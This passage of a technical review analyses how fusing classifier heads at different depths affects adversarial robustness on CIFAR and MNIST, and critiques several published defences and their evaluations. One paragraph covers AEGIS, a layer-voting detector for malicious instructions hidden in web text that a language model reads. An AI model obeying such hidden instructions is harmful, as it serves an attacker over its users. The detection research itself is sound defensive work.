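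For heads at different depths, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replace the median with the $k$-th highest score, because early heads are less accurate and a median would give them too much influence. The result depends heavily on $k$. With $k = 1$, every class scores 0, because the per-class subtraction sets each class's highest score to 0. With three heads, $k = 2$ is the median, and $k = 3$ takes the lowest scores, −9 for dog and −3 for car, so car wins.

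Any class that at least $k$ heads rank first scores exactly 0, the highest possible value. With seven heads and $k = 3$, an attacker who makes three heads predict the same wrong class therefore forces a tie, even though the other four still predict dog.

To test which subtractions matter, Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten separate ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10 by the median and attacked the ensemble with perturbations of up to 4/255. They repeated the test on CIFAR-100 with heads at several depths of one network, which had some adversarial training and took in noisy copies of each image at several resolutions. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

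| Subtractions | Ten networks, median | One network, second-highest score | One network, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 46.88 | 40.62 |
| Per head only | 4 | 46.88 | 48.44 |
| Per class only | 0 | 1.56 | 0.00 |
| Per class, then per head | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Per head, then per class | 22 | 57.81 | 39.06 |

The per-class subtraction can fail even on a clean image if it comes first. Suppose all three heads recognise a dog, with dog and car scores of (2, 0), (3, 0) and (9, 0). Subtracting the best dog score, 9, leaves dog with −7, −6 and 0, while car keeps 0 from every head. Car then wins with a median of 0, against −6 for dog. Doing the per-head subtraction first prevents this because it gives every head's top class the same score.

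The last column indicates how noisy these results are. Subtracting a head's maximum lowers all of that head's class scores equally, so it can't change which class has the highest mean. The first two rows of that column therefore describe the same classifier, and the 7.8-point difference between their scores must come from randomness in the network or in the tests. The full rule's 10.9-point lead over per-head subtraction in the middle column is not much larger, so the rise from 4% to 22% for the ten networks is better evidence that the order matters.

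It is less clear why the per-class subtraction should help. It only affects classes that no head ranks first, and it raises their scores. If a third class, truck, scores five points below the top class at every head, its scores after the per-head subtraction are −5, −5 and −5. The per-class subtraction raises all three to zero, so truck ties with dog.

The same subtraction also hides an attack's progress from the attacker. Raising truck's score by one point at every head leaves its fused score unchanged until truck becomes the highest-scoring class at some head, so until then the gradient doesn't show that the attack is getting closer. This may account for some of the measured robustness, and Zhang and colleagues later found gradient masking in the complete defence.

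### How far the decision boundary moves

To estimate how much fusion increases the required perturbation, fix one wrong class and let $m_l(x)$ be the true class's lead over it at head $l$. Assume all $K$ heads have the same lead $m$ on the clean image. As before, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes each lead by roughly $v_l \cdot \delta$, where $v_l = \nabla_x m_l(x)$.

Assume also that every gradient $v_l$ has the same length $g$ (a scalar, not one of the heads $g_l$) and that every pair of gradients has the same cosine $\rho$. The shortest perturbation that fools one head points directly against that head's gradient and has length $m/g$.

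The summed lead starts at $Km$ and its gradient is $\sum_l v_l$. The squared length of that gradient contains $K$ terms equal to $g^2$ and $K(K-1)$ cross terms equal to $\rho g^2$:

$$\Big\|\sum_l v_l\Big\|_2^2 = K g^2\big(1 + (K-1)\rho\big).$$

Dividing the summed lead by the length of its gradient gives the $L_2$ distance to the fused boundary:

$$r_K = \frac{Km}{\big\|\sum_l v_l\big\|_2} = \frac{m}{g}\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}.$$

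The square root is the gain from fusion. The table shows it for several numbers of heads.

| Heads | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.26 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.53 | 1.37 | 1 |
| No limit | no limit | 3.16 | 1.41 | 1 |

Four heads with unrelated gradients double the distance. If the cosine between their gradients is 0.5, they increase it by 26%, and if the gradients are identical, they add nothing. For any positive cosine $\rho$, the distance grows by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, however many heads the network has.

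The formula also shows that a joint attack is still possible when the gradients are unrelated. When $\rho = 0$, a step against the sum of the gradients lowers the lead at every head at once, but the perturbation must be $\sqrt{K}$ times as long.

Whether this increase in the required perturbation is enough depends on how large a perturbation the network required to begin with. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner report a mean distance of 0.33. A budget of 8/255 per pixel value permits a distance of at most 1.74, and moving the boundary that far takes a gain of about 5.3, or 28 equally strong heads with unrelated gradients. If the cosine between the heads' gradients were above about 0.036, no number of heads would be enough. This is a demanding standard, because an attacker with a per-pixel limit can use the full 1.74 in only some directions, but it shows how weakly correlated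 the gradients must be when the network is otherwise undefended.

Wu, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness*, derived a matching result for separate networks. They measure vulnerability as the largest change that a perturbation within the budget can make to the ensemble's average loss. Written in terms of $\bar\rho$, the average correlation between two networks' gradients, their result makes vulnerability proportional to

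$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\bar\rho}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of networks and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each network's loss gradient. If every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, this is proportional to the reciprocal of the gain above. Their theorem assumes that the gradients are independent, which would make every correlation zero, so it presumably needs only that they have the same distribution.

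*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) is closer to fusion because it studies one shared network with several heads. It finds that vulnerability is proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ independent tasks. But the heads in a fused classifier all predict the same label from overlapping computations, so unrelated gradients are a less natural assumption for them than for heads that perform different tasks.

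Opposing gradients would be even better. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) gives −1 as the ideal cosine between the gradients of two networks, and trains larger ensembles to reduce the highest cosine between any pair. With $K > 2$ heads, the average pairwise cosine can't go below $-1/(K-1)$, which is −1/3 for four heads. At that limit the gradients cancel and the formula gives an infinite distance. No real network is that robust, so the linear estimate is no longer useful there.

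### Why the per-pixel limit changes the gain

Most CIFAR experiments limit the largest change to any pixel value, which is an $L_\infty$ budget, so the $L_2$ formula does not directly apply. Wu and colleagues show that for an attack limited in the $L_p$ norm, the gradient should be measured in the $L_q$ norm, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For an $L_\infty$ budget, this is the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute gradient values, and the distance to the fused boundary is $Km / \|\sum_l v_l\|_1$.

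A cosine of zero between the gradients does not determine this distance. For example, two heads might classify an image with two pixel values. If their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each head depends on a different pixel value. An $L_\infty$ attacker can change both by the full budget, so fooling the sum takes no more budget than fooling one head. If the gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), a change to the second pixel value that helps fool one head makes the other harder to fool, so fooling the sum takes twice the budget of fooling one head.

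Both pairs of gradients are at right angles and have an $L_2$ gain of 1.41, but the $L_\infty$ gain is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. To predict robustness at 8/255, a team should therefore measure the $L_1$ norm of the summed gradient as well as the cosines.

### Weak heads and unequal scales

Early heads are usually less accurate than the final head, so assuming equal leads favors fusion. Suppose the final head leads by 4 and an early head by 1, with gradients of length 2 at right angles. The final head alone has a boundary at distance $4/2 = 2$. The equal sum has a lead of 5 and a gradient of length $2\sqrt{2}$, so its boundary is at distance $5/(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 1.77$. Adding the early head makes the classifier easier to fool here, even though that head is correct and its gradient is orthogonal to the final head's.

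A weighted sum can avoid this loss. When the gradients are at right angles, the best weight for each head is proportional to $m_l / \|v_l\|^2$, and the resulting distance is

$$\sqrt{\sum_l \left(\frac{m_l}{\|v_l\|}\right)^2}.$$

In the example, the final head gets four times the early head's weight, and the distance is $\sqrt{2^2 + 0.5^2} = 2.06$. That is only 3% larger than with the final head alone.

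Enough correlation removes even this small benefit. If the two heads' gradients have equal length, the weaker head should get a positive weight only when the cosine $\rho$ between the gradients is less than the ratio of the weaker head's lead to the stronger head's. That ratio is 0.25 here, so the best fused classifier leaves out the early head when $\rho$ is 0.25 or higher. The early head may be strong on another image, so a fixed set of weights has to compromise between images.

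The gain also depends on the relative scale of the heads' logits. Multiplying all of one head's logits by ten makes its lead and its gradient ten times as large, so that head is exactly as easy to fool as before, but it now dominates the sum. With four equal heads and unrelated gradients, rescaling one head this way reduces the gain from 2 to 1.28.

*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) addresses the same problem with separate networks. It first normalises their margins, because comparing margins on different scales is not very meaningful, and then searches for weights that make the combined margin large. The hope is that parts of the networks' responses to a perturbation cancel in the weighted sum.

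Unequal strengths and scales may explain a disappointing result for simple averaging. Fort and Lakshminarayanan put linear heads along the depth of a ResNet152 and a vision transformer and averaged the logits. As the attacks grew larger, the average lost its robust accuracy at around 3/255, about where the last layer alone did, while CrossMax kept some accuracy at 5/255. Averaging brought little visible gain even though the ResNet152's heads had seemed largely decorrelated in attacks on one head at a time.

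### The robustness of a vote

In the linear model, the gain from a vote depends on how many heads the attacker has to change. If $t$ wrong heads are enough to change the result, the smallest perturbation is $(m/g)\sqrt{t/(1+(t-1)\rho)}$. With three equal heads, the attacker must change two, so the gain is 1.41 if the heads' gradients are unrelated. Averaging the same heads gives a gain of 1.73.

Voting is more robust than an unweighted sum when one head is much more sensitive than the others. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 in each of three heads, whose gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1, 1 and 9. A perturbation of length 0.99 is enough to change the sum's prediction, but changing the vote takes 3.02 because the attacker must flip at least one of the insensitive heads. A sum with the best weights withstands perturbations up to 4.26, but only if the designer knows which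 head is fragile.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) includes a proposition about votes across layers. The paper's system, AEGIS, looks for malicious instructions hidden in text that a language model reads, such as a web page. It projects the model's hidden state at each of several layers onto a unit vector $w_l$, and the layer votes "attack" if the result reaches a threshold $b_l$. AEGIS flags the text if at least $\Gamma$ layers vote "attack".

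For harmless text with hidden state $h_l$, the distance to a false alarm at layer $l$ is $R_l = b_l - w_l \cdot h_l$. According to the proposition, the whole system's distance to a false alarm is "exactly" the $\Gamma$-th smallest of these values, $R_{(\Gamma)}$.

The proof shows only that the distance is at least $R_{(\Gamma)}$, because a smaller perturbation can change at most $\Gamma - 1$ layers, which is too few. The distance may be larger, since there may be no perturbation of length $R_{(\Gamma)}$ that changes $\Gamma$ layers together. Suppose two layers must both vote "attack", each has $R_l = 1$, and their directions are at right angles. The shortest perturbation that changes both has length $\sqrt{2}$. If the directions were opposite, no perturbation could change both.

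Chen and colleagues call the result a lower bound in the text before the proposition, and their commentary says that differing directions should increase the distance. So "at least" is the right reading, with equality when the directions coincide.

The proposition also covers a narrow case. It assumes that every layer's hidden state receives the same perturbation, whereas a real attacker edits the text, which changes each layer differently. It covers only false alarms, not attacks the detector misses. The result also doesn't apply to AEGIS's default configuration, which adds up standardised scores instead of counting votes.

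The counting argument carries over to images without a linear approximation. Let $r_l(x)$ be the size of the smallest pixel perturbation that makes head $l$ wrong. If the vote can change only when at least $\Gamma$ heads are wrong, the attacker needs a perturbation at least as large as the $\Gamma$-th smallest $r_l(x)$. For a majority vote among three heads, that is the second smallest. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ResNet152, direct attacks at 8/255 fooled all five of the probes they showed, so the bound does not rule out a successful attack of that size on a vote among those five.

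### Votes among heads that share layers

Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, varied how much of the network the voting heads share. They gave each CIFAR-10 class a 16-bit codeword and trained 16 binary heads, each predicting one bit. The system picks the class whose codeword best fits the outputs. Any two codewords differ in at least eight bits, so if the system counted wrong bits, an attacker would have to flip at least four heads. Instead, it adds up the heads' outputs after limiting each to between −1 and 1, which makes the system differentiable and stops any single head from dominating.

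In two of the designs, groups of heads share the first nine of eleven convolutional layers. The table shows accuracy in percent on clean images and under 200 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. The attack kept any successful perturbation it found at any step.

| Heads that share early layers | Clean images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of four | 88.5 | 1.4 |
| Pairs | 87.5 | 7.1 |
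| None | 85.8 | 26.4 |

More heads fail together when they share more. With groups of four, attacked images most often had eight wrong bits, the minimum distance between codewords, although four would have been enough. With independent heads, the number was more often close to four.

Heads at different depths of one network also share layers, which is a bad sign for fusion. The comparison with Philippon and Gagné's heads is inexact, though, because theirs all branch off at the same layer and depth heads branch off at different ones. Even complete independence doesn't guarantee robustness, since sixteen separate ordinary classifiers that summed their probabilities scored 0.4% under the same attack.

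Longer codewords did not help either. With 64 independent heads, the code can correct 15 wrong bits instead of three, yet accuracy under the strongest $L_\infty$ attack was 23.6%, slightly lower than with 16 heads. Philippon and Gagné think the longer codes gave the heads more similar tasks, which would fit the limit of $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ on the gain from adding heads. They used only gradient-based attacks, so the scores for the independent heads may be somewhat too high.

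### Beyond the linear approximation

All the distances above that depend on a cosine rely on the assumption that a head's gradient at the clean image still describes the head at the decision boundary. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) states that its method relies on a similar assumption, that for most images and reasonable perturbations, a network's confidence falls if and only if the perturbation points against the gradient.

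Curvature can make that assumption badly wrong. Consider two heads whose leads depend on two pixel changes, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$:

$$m_1 = 1 - \delta_1, \qquad m_2 = 1 - \delta_2 - 5\delta_1^2.$$

At the clean image the gradients are at right angles, and the formula predicts that the boundary of the sum is at 1.41. But the second head becomes sensitive to $\delta_1$ as soon as $\delta_1$ moves away from zero. At $\delta_1 = 0.5$ the cosine between the gradients is already 0.98, and the summed lead reaches zero at $\delta_1 = 0.54$. An attack such as PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step, can find this direction, but measuring the cosine only at the clean image does not reveal it.

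*TRS* (2021), a method for training ensembles of separate networks, reduces the similarity between the networks' loss gradients. It also makes the networks smoother, so that low similarity at the clean image is more likely to persist nearby.

The formula can also overestimate the distance when the loss is nearly flat. If a head's output saturates, its gradient is close to zero, so the formula puts the boundary very far away even though a larger step may cross it easily. Fusion rules that use a median or a vote add more flat regions. To predict the gain for a real network, researchers would need the leads and gradients of every head along the path of a successful joint attack.

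## Networks trained on concatenated block features

The distances above are for a fixed lead and gradient at each head, but training can change both. If early blocks feed the classifier directly during training, they may end up with stronger evidence of the class than a probe finds in an already trained network. Three designs published between 2020 and 2023 bear on this, but each changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change raised robust accuracy.

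### How the Defensive Feature Layer joins the stages

Hassanin, Radwan and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks in Very Deep Networks*, noticed that deeper ResNets learned less well than shallower ones when they trained them on PGD examples. Their remedy, the Defensive Feature Layer, gives the classifier direct access to the earlier stages of a ResNet50:

1. The image passes through the network's $m$ convolutional stages, which produce the feature maps $F_1, \dots, F_m$.
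2. Every map except the last goes through its own deconvolution block $D_j$, a small learned layer meant to remove the perturbation and keep the image's detail.
3. Max-pooling shrinks the results to the height and width of $F_m$ by keeping only the largest value in each window.
4. The network stacks all the maps and classifies the stack,

$$F = \big[F_m,\; D_1(F_1),\; \dots,\; D_{m-1}(F_{m-1})\big].$$

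Concatenation leaves the last stage's features unchanged, including any damage from the attack. Features from the early stages can correct an error there only by outweighing it.

The deconvolution blocks may not be able to remove much noise. Their kernels are 1×1, so each block mixes channels at a single position and cannot average neighbouring positions as Xie and colleagues' denoising filters do. Max-pooling may even preferentially keep the noise. In a standard ResNet50, the first stage's maps are eight times as wide and as tall as the last stage's, so pooling them to the same size keeps one value in 64, and a false activation survives whenever it is the largest in its window.

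Hassanin and colleagues also changed the loss by adding two terms to cross-entropy. The first measures the distance between an image's features and the learned centre of its class, which training should reduce. The second measures the separation between classes, which training should increase. As printed, the formula adds both terms to a loss that training minimises, which would pull the classes together, so the second term is presumably missing a minus sign.

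### Eight versions of one network

The new loss works without fusion, so it is a confound. Hassanin and colleagues also trained some networks with only the layer and others with only the loss. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step attacks with a budget of 0.03 (about 7.7/255).

| Training images | Network | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ResNet50 | 21.4 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
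| Clean | With the layer | 44.60 | 35.40 | 48.50 |
| Clean | With the loss | 42.50 | 31.40 | 43.10 |
| Clean | With both | 43.85 | 38.70 | 53.07 |
| Adversarial | ResNet50 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | With the layer | 90.31 | 64.67 | 57.30 |
| Adversarial | With the loss | 90.61 | 70.45 | 58.20 |
| Adversarial | With both | 91.80 | 74.50 | 61.30 |

Hassanin and colleagues' results tables leave out accuracy on clean images, so they don't show what the layer costs or gains there.

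Compared with the plain ResNet50, the layer seems to add 35 points against PGD after ordinary training and 65 after adversarial training. When both networks use the new loss, the layer adds 7.3 and 4.1 points. The second comparison is much fairer, because it changes only the layer and because something clearly went wrong with the plain adversarially trained network. That network scored 2.2% against FGSM, while the ResNet50 trained without adversarial examples scored 21.4%. *AGAIN* (Yin, Yao and colleagues, CVPR 2023) reports 46.88% against a ten-step attack at 8/255 from plain adversarial training of a ResNet18, a smaller network.

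Hassanin and colleagues attribute their layer's benefit to the shortcut it gives gradients, which otherwise fade on the way back to the early layers of a deep network. With the layer added, the deeper network did better in PGD training, with a validation accuracy of 64.8% for ResNet50 and 60.5% for ResNet18. If they are right, the layer may improve on the plain ResNet50 mainly because it makes adversarial training work at all. That would be useful, but it is a different effect from early blocks correcting the last block's errors under attack at test time.

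On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the layer alone raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0.0% to 59.60% after ordinary training and from 57.19% to 96.63% after adversarial training. Adding the loss lowered the first result to 57.54% and raised the second to 98.31%. Ten steps is a short search at that budget, and Li and colleagues' decoder lost all its accuracy on MNIST when the search was longer.

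### Whether the attacks tested the fused network

Hassanin and colleagues don't say whether they computed their attacks through the fused classifier. Their wording adds to the doubt because they associate ordinary training with black-box attacks and adversarial training with white-box ones, although how a network was trained doesn't determine what an attacker knows about it. If they computed the attacks on a plain ResNet50 and transferred them to the fused network, the table shows only how well that network resists attackers who ignore the fusion.

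If the attacks went through the whole network, some of the scores are hard to believe. An ordinarily trained network with the layer kept 35.40% accuracy under PGD. Hu and colleagues' ordinarily trained network with several exits and Philippon and Gagné's group of separate ordinary classifiers both kept almost no accuracy under longer PGD attacks at about the same budget. For its score to be right, concatenation would have to be far better than those other ways of combining predictions.

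The Carlini-Wagner column has a more specific problem. Hassanin and colleagues give the attack's constant as $c = 0.1$, whereas Carlini and Wagner search for a value that succeeds on each image. Suppose the true class leads by $m$ and the lead falls by $g$ for each unit of distance $\delta$ the attacker moves. Until the lead reaches zero, the attack minimises

$$\delta^2 + c\,(m - g\delta),$$

which is smallest at $\delta = cg/2$. With $c = 0.1$ the attack stops at a distance of $0.05g$, whether or not it has reached the boundary. For $g = 10$ that is 0.5, although a per-pixel budget of 0.03 allows FGSM to move as far as 1.66. Dividing all the network's logits by ten would leave every prediction the same and cut the stopping distance to 0.05. If Hassanin and colleagues held $c$ fixed, an image could count as correctly classified because the attack had settled for a small perturbation. This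 may be why FGSM did more damage than Carlini-Wagner to the network with the layer after ordinary training.

The adversarially trained networks' scores also look too high. The 91.80% against FGSM is higher than the 87.3% that Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached on clean images. Hassanin and colleagues trained with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples. If the scores in the FGSM column come from networks trained on FGSM, they probably reflect the overfitting to FGSM that Mądry and colleagues described.

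The 74.50% against PGD is about 15 points above the best of the eleven ResNet18s that Yin and colleagues compared three years later, at nearly the same budget. The gap between the two teams' WideResNets is also about 15 points. Fusion can't be the main reason, because the networks with only the new loss score almost as high. Weak attacks are a more likely explanation than a large advance that later work overlooked. The 4.1 points that the layer adds on top of the loss were measured with the same attacks, so they may be unreliable too.

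### Branches joined by a feature pyramid

Wei, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness on Single Model via Feature Fusion and Ensemble Diversity*, sought to give small internet-connected devices that can run only one network the robustness of several. They added branches to a base network, fused the branches' features with a feature pyramid, and trained the branches to differ, using a measure of their diversity.

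Feature pyramids come from object detection. In the standard form, the network starts from its deepest features, enlarges them to the size of the next shallower map and adds the two, then repeats this towards the input:

$$P_L = C_L(h_L), \qquad P_l = C_l(h_l) + \mathrm{up}(P_{l+1}),$$

where $C_l$ is a 1×1 convolution that gives every map the same number of channels and "up" enlarges a map. A shallow branch therefore gets fine spatial detail from its own depth and more abstract information from the later ones.

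In this arrangement, an attack that adds a large error to $h_L$ affects every branch, because each $P_l$ adds in an enlarged copy of everything deeper. Separate heads at different depths would not share that error. If Wei and colleagues' pyramid has the standard form, it makes the branches' errors more alike, and the diversity training has to make them differ again. Measures of ensemble diversity usually reward members for ranking the wrong classes differently while agreeing on the right one. *NEO-KD* trained its exits towards a similar goal, and on CIFAR-10 its separate labels lowered robust accuracy when used alone.

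Wei and colleagues tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their abstract, they report the gains only as multiples of the original network's accuracy. Accuracy was more than five times the original under FGSM and three other gradient-based attacks. It was up to ten times the original under Carlini-Wagner, its variant EAD, which also favours changing few pixels, and JSMA, which alters a handful of pixels by a large amount. They also report that accuracy on clean images did not fall and that adversarial training improved the defence further.

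The multiples limit how accurate the original network could have been, but they don't show how accurate the defended network is. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a fivefold gain means that the original network scored below 20%, and a tenfold gain means that it scored 10% or less. A tenfold gain from 8% would give 80%. The same gain from 0.6%, the accuracy of Hassanin and colleagues' undefended ResNet50 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, would give only 6%.

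The abstract also doesn't give the attack budgets, the number of steps or whether the attacks went through the branches and the pyramid. Wei and colleagues submitted the paper in July 2019, before AutoAttack existed. Because the method adds branches, a pyramid and a diversity term together, a comparison with the original network can't show which of them helped.

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Orthogonal Diversity* takes a related approach. It embeds several paths in one network, constrains them to be orthogonal, and adds a loss that enlarges the margin between classes. Here too, an improvement over an ordinary network could come from any of these three changes.

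### What AGAIN fuses

AGAIN includes a step called hybrid feature fusion, which mixes the features of different images at a single layer during training. It doesn't combine features from different depths.

Take the features $A$ of one image at that layer and the features $A'$ of another image in the same training batch. For each channel, compute the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ over all positions. Yin and colleagues use an existing technique, AdaIN, to make two hybrids: $A^1$ has the pattern of $A$ with the mean and standard deviation of $A'$, and $A^2$ has the reverse. They then blend all four means with random weights that add up to one,

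$$\hat\mu = \gamma_1\mu(A) + \gamma_2\mu(A') + \gamma_3\mu(A^1) + \gamma_4\mu(A^2),$$

blend the standard deviations in the same way, and give the result to the original image:

$$A_{\text{new}} = \hat\sigma\,\frac{A - \mu(A)}{\sigma(A)} + \hat\mu.$$

Yin and colleagues present the four-way blend as richer than earlier methods. But by construction $A^1$ has exactly the mean of $A'$, and $A^2$ has exactly the mean of $A$. The formula therefore reduces to a blend of two images:

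$$\hat\mu = \lambda\,\mu(A) + (1-\lambda)\,\mu(A'), \qquad \lambda = \gamma_1 + \gamma_4.$$

The same holds for the standard deviations. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the first image, and mean 4 and standard deviation 3 in the second. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the new mean is 2.5 and the new standard deviation is 1.5, so a position with value 3 changes to 4. The order of the positions from weakest to strongest stays the same, and so does the image's label.

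This is data augmentation applied to features instead of pixels. It trains the network not to rely on a channel's overall level or spread. That may help against attacks, since *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that PGD shifts both the means and the standard deviations of CIFAR-10 features.

AGAIN's other component comes closer to fusion across depths. Yin and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks base their decisions on a slightly smaller area of the image than ordinary networks, averaging 51.8% of the image against 54.9% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. To widen this area, they attach an auxiliary linear head to an intermediate layer and multiply each channel by the head's weight for a class. During training, the multiplier is a weighted average, with 60% from the true class's weight and 40% from that of a randomly drawn class. At test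 time, it is the weight for the class the head predicts. The reweighted features continue to the output, so a prediction made at one depth influences the decision made deeper in the network.

The main experiments place the module at the last of ResNet18's four stages, so early evidence has little opportunity to help. Moving the module to the first stage reduced clean accuracy from 87.88% to 59.52%.

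### What AGAIN adds to adversarial training

Yin and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with and without each component, using ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested at the same budget. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Added to adversarial training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.25 | 42.36 | 43.75 |
| Feature mixing | 86.19 | 44.71 | 43.91 |
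| Channel reweighting | 86.33 | 52.74 | 53.97 |
| Both | 87.88 | 54.43 | 55.80 |

Mixing adds 2.4 points against PGD when used alone and 1.7 on top of reweighting. The first gain is measured from a doubtful baseline of 42.36% for plain adversarial training. In Yin and colleagues' main comparison, plain adversarial training has the same clean accuracy, 84.25%, but scores 46.56% under 20-step PGD. Compared with that higher score, mixing alone lowers robust accuracy by 1.9 points. The gain on top of reweighting doesn't depend on the doubtful baseline, but it is small enough that differences between training runs could account for much of it.

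Reweighting has the larger effect, and the size of that effect depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Yin and colleagues ran AutoAttack and an adaptive attack that used the losses of both the main output and the auxiliary head. The next table shows accuracy with and without the full method for plain adversarial training and for AWP, a version that also perturbs the network's weights during training.

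| Network and training | Clean images | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, plain | 84.25 | 45.75 | 41.69 |
| ResNet18, plain with AGAIN | 87.88 | 55.80 | 49.31 |
| ResNet18, AWP | 79.45 | 51.17 | 49.40 |
| ResNet18, AWP with AGAIN | 86.52 | 61.19 | 51.89 |
| WideResNet, AWP | 84.12 | 56.08 | 53.19 |
| WideResNet, AWP with AGAIN | 90.31 | 68.13 | 53.59 |

AGAIN adds between 10 and 12 points against Carlini-Wagner in all three cases. Against AutoAttack it adds 7.6, 2.5 and 0.4 points, the last of which is within the standard error of half a point. Yin and colleagues attribute the strong Carlini-Wagner scores to tighter class clusters, which leave a larger margin to cross, but a larger margin should also protect against AutoAttack. Some of the difference between the two attacks probably comes from the reweighting step, because the multipliers jump when the auxiliary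 head changes its predicted class, and gradients don't capture that jump.

AGAIN raised the WideResNet's accuracy on clean images by 6.2 points without reducing its accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas defences often improve one and worsen the other.

### Secret tokens in a vision transformer

Concatenation would be easy to test on a vision transformer because every layer has the same width. The class tokens from all twelve layers of ViT-B could go into one vector of 9,216 numbers without pooling or resizing. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) instead defends a transformer by changing its input. It trains a few extra tokens for DINOv2, a large pretrained vision transformer, and adds them to those from the image. The extra tokens kept the model's features much closer to the originals under an attack that otherwise turned them almost at right angles.

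The designers assume that the tokens remain secret, and they computed the attacks on the model without them. The test therefore doesn't measure robustness to attacks computed on the defended model, and neither does a test that transfers attacks from an unfused network to a fused one.

### Separating fusion from what comes with it

Extra parameters are the easiest confound to estimate. If each deconvolution block in the Defensive Feature Layer keeps its stage's number of channels, the layer adds $256^2 + 512^2 + 1024^2$, or about 1.4 million, weights to a ResNet50 with four stages. That is roughly 6% of the network, which is unlikely to explain a large gain in robustness alone. A stricter control would keep the added blocks but feed all of them from the last stage, much as Xie and colleagues' null blocks kept the convolution and removed the filter. The classifier would then have about as many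 weights but use features from only one depth.

An extra loss is easy to control for when it also works on an unfused network, as Hassanin and colleagues' does. Wei and colleagues' diversity loss needs several heads to compare, so a fair baseline for their design would attach the same number of branches to the last stage and train them with the same diversity loss. If those branches did as well as branches at different depths, the gain would come from the ensemble rather than from the use of different depths.

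In adversarial training, each network's examples have to be generated against that network as it trains, with its fusion rule included. A fused network trained on examples made against an unfused copy would learn only from attacks that don't account for its early features. The fused network and the baseline also need the same budget, number of steps and stopping rule, and the baseline has to have trained successfully.

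The effect of the gradient shortcut is harder to isolate, because any connection from an early block to the classifier creates one. A researcher could train the fused network normally, then freeze its blocks, discard the early features and adversarially train a new classifier on the last stage alone. If robust accuracy hardly changed under an adaptive attack on each version, the connections would have helped by improving the last stage's features during training. If it dropped, the original classifier would have been using the earlier blocks' features to make its decisions.

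## How the number and choice of blocks matters against FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner

The linear model suggests caution in choosing which blocks to fuse and how many, because a weak early head can bring the decision boundary closer and each extra head adds less when gradients overlap. A direct test would fuse different sets of blocks in one network and attack each version with full knowledge of its fusion rule. Published ablations instead either vary the blocks under a single attack or vary the attack without separating the blocks.

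### Which blocks should vote

In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a vote among some middle blocks and left out the last ones. They used two CIFAR-10 networks without adversarial training, a ResNet-20 with nine residual blocks and a ResNet-18 with eight.

Their method needs no trained heads. At each block $l$ they average the features of all training images in class $c$ and scale the result to length one, which gives a class centre $\mu_{c,l}$. The block then picks the class whose centre points in the direction closest to that of the image's features:

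$$\hat{y}_l(x) = \arg\max_c \frac{h_l(x)\cdot \mu_{c,l}}{\|h_l(x)\|}.$$

The system adds up these similarities over the earlier blocks and flags the image as adversarial if the best-matching class scores below a threshold. It keeps the network's usual answer for unflagged images and uses an equally weighted vote of blocks 2, 3 and 4 for flagged ones.

Sun and colleagues attacked the networks with AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. On ResNet-20, the system classified 44.17% of attacked images correctly, up from 4.91% for the unmodified network, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92.03% to 82.77%. On ResNet-18, accuracy under attack rose from 4.9% to 46.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.24% to 80.01%.

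The choice of blocks mattered more than the number. On ResNet-20, blocks 3 and 4 together scored 43.00%, while blocks 2 and 4 scored 36.26% and blocks 2 and 3 scored 37.16%. Adding block 2 to the best pair gained only 1.2 points. The pattern was the same on ResNet-18, where adding a third block gained 1.0 point.

These scores don't fit the voting rule that Sun and colleagues describe, in which the last of the voting blocks settles a tie. Two blocks with equal votes either agree or tie, so a pair should always return the later block's answer. Both pairs that include block 4 should therefore have identical scores, but they differ by 6.7 points on each network. The actual rule must have been different, and may also have used the size of the similarities, so it is hard to tell what the second block contributed. There is also no score for a single block within the full system. Used separately,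 blocks 2, 3 and 4 each classified more than 35% of attacked images correctly on ResNet-20.

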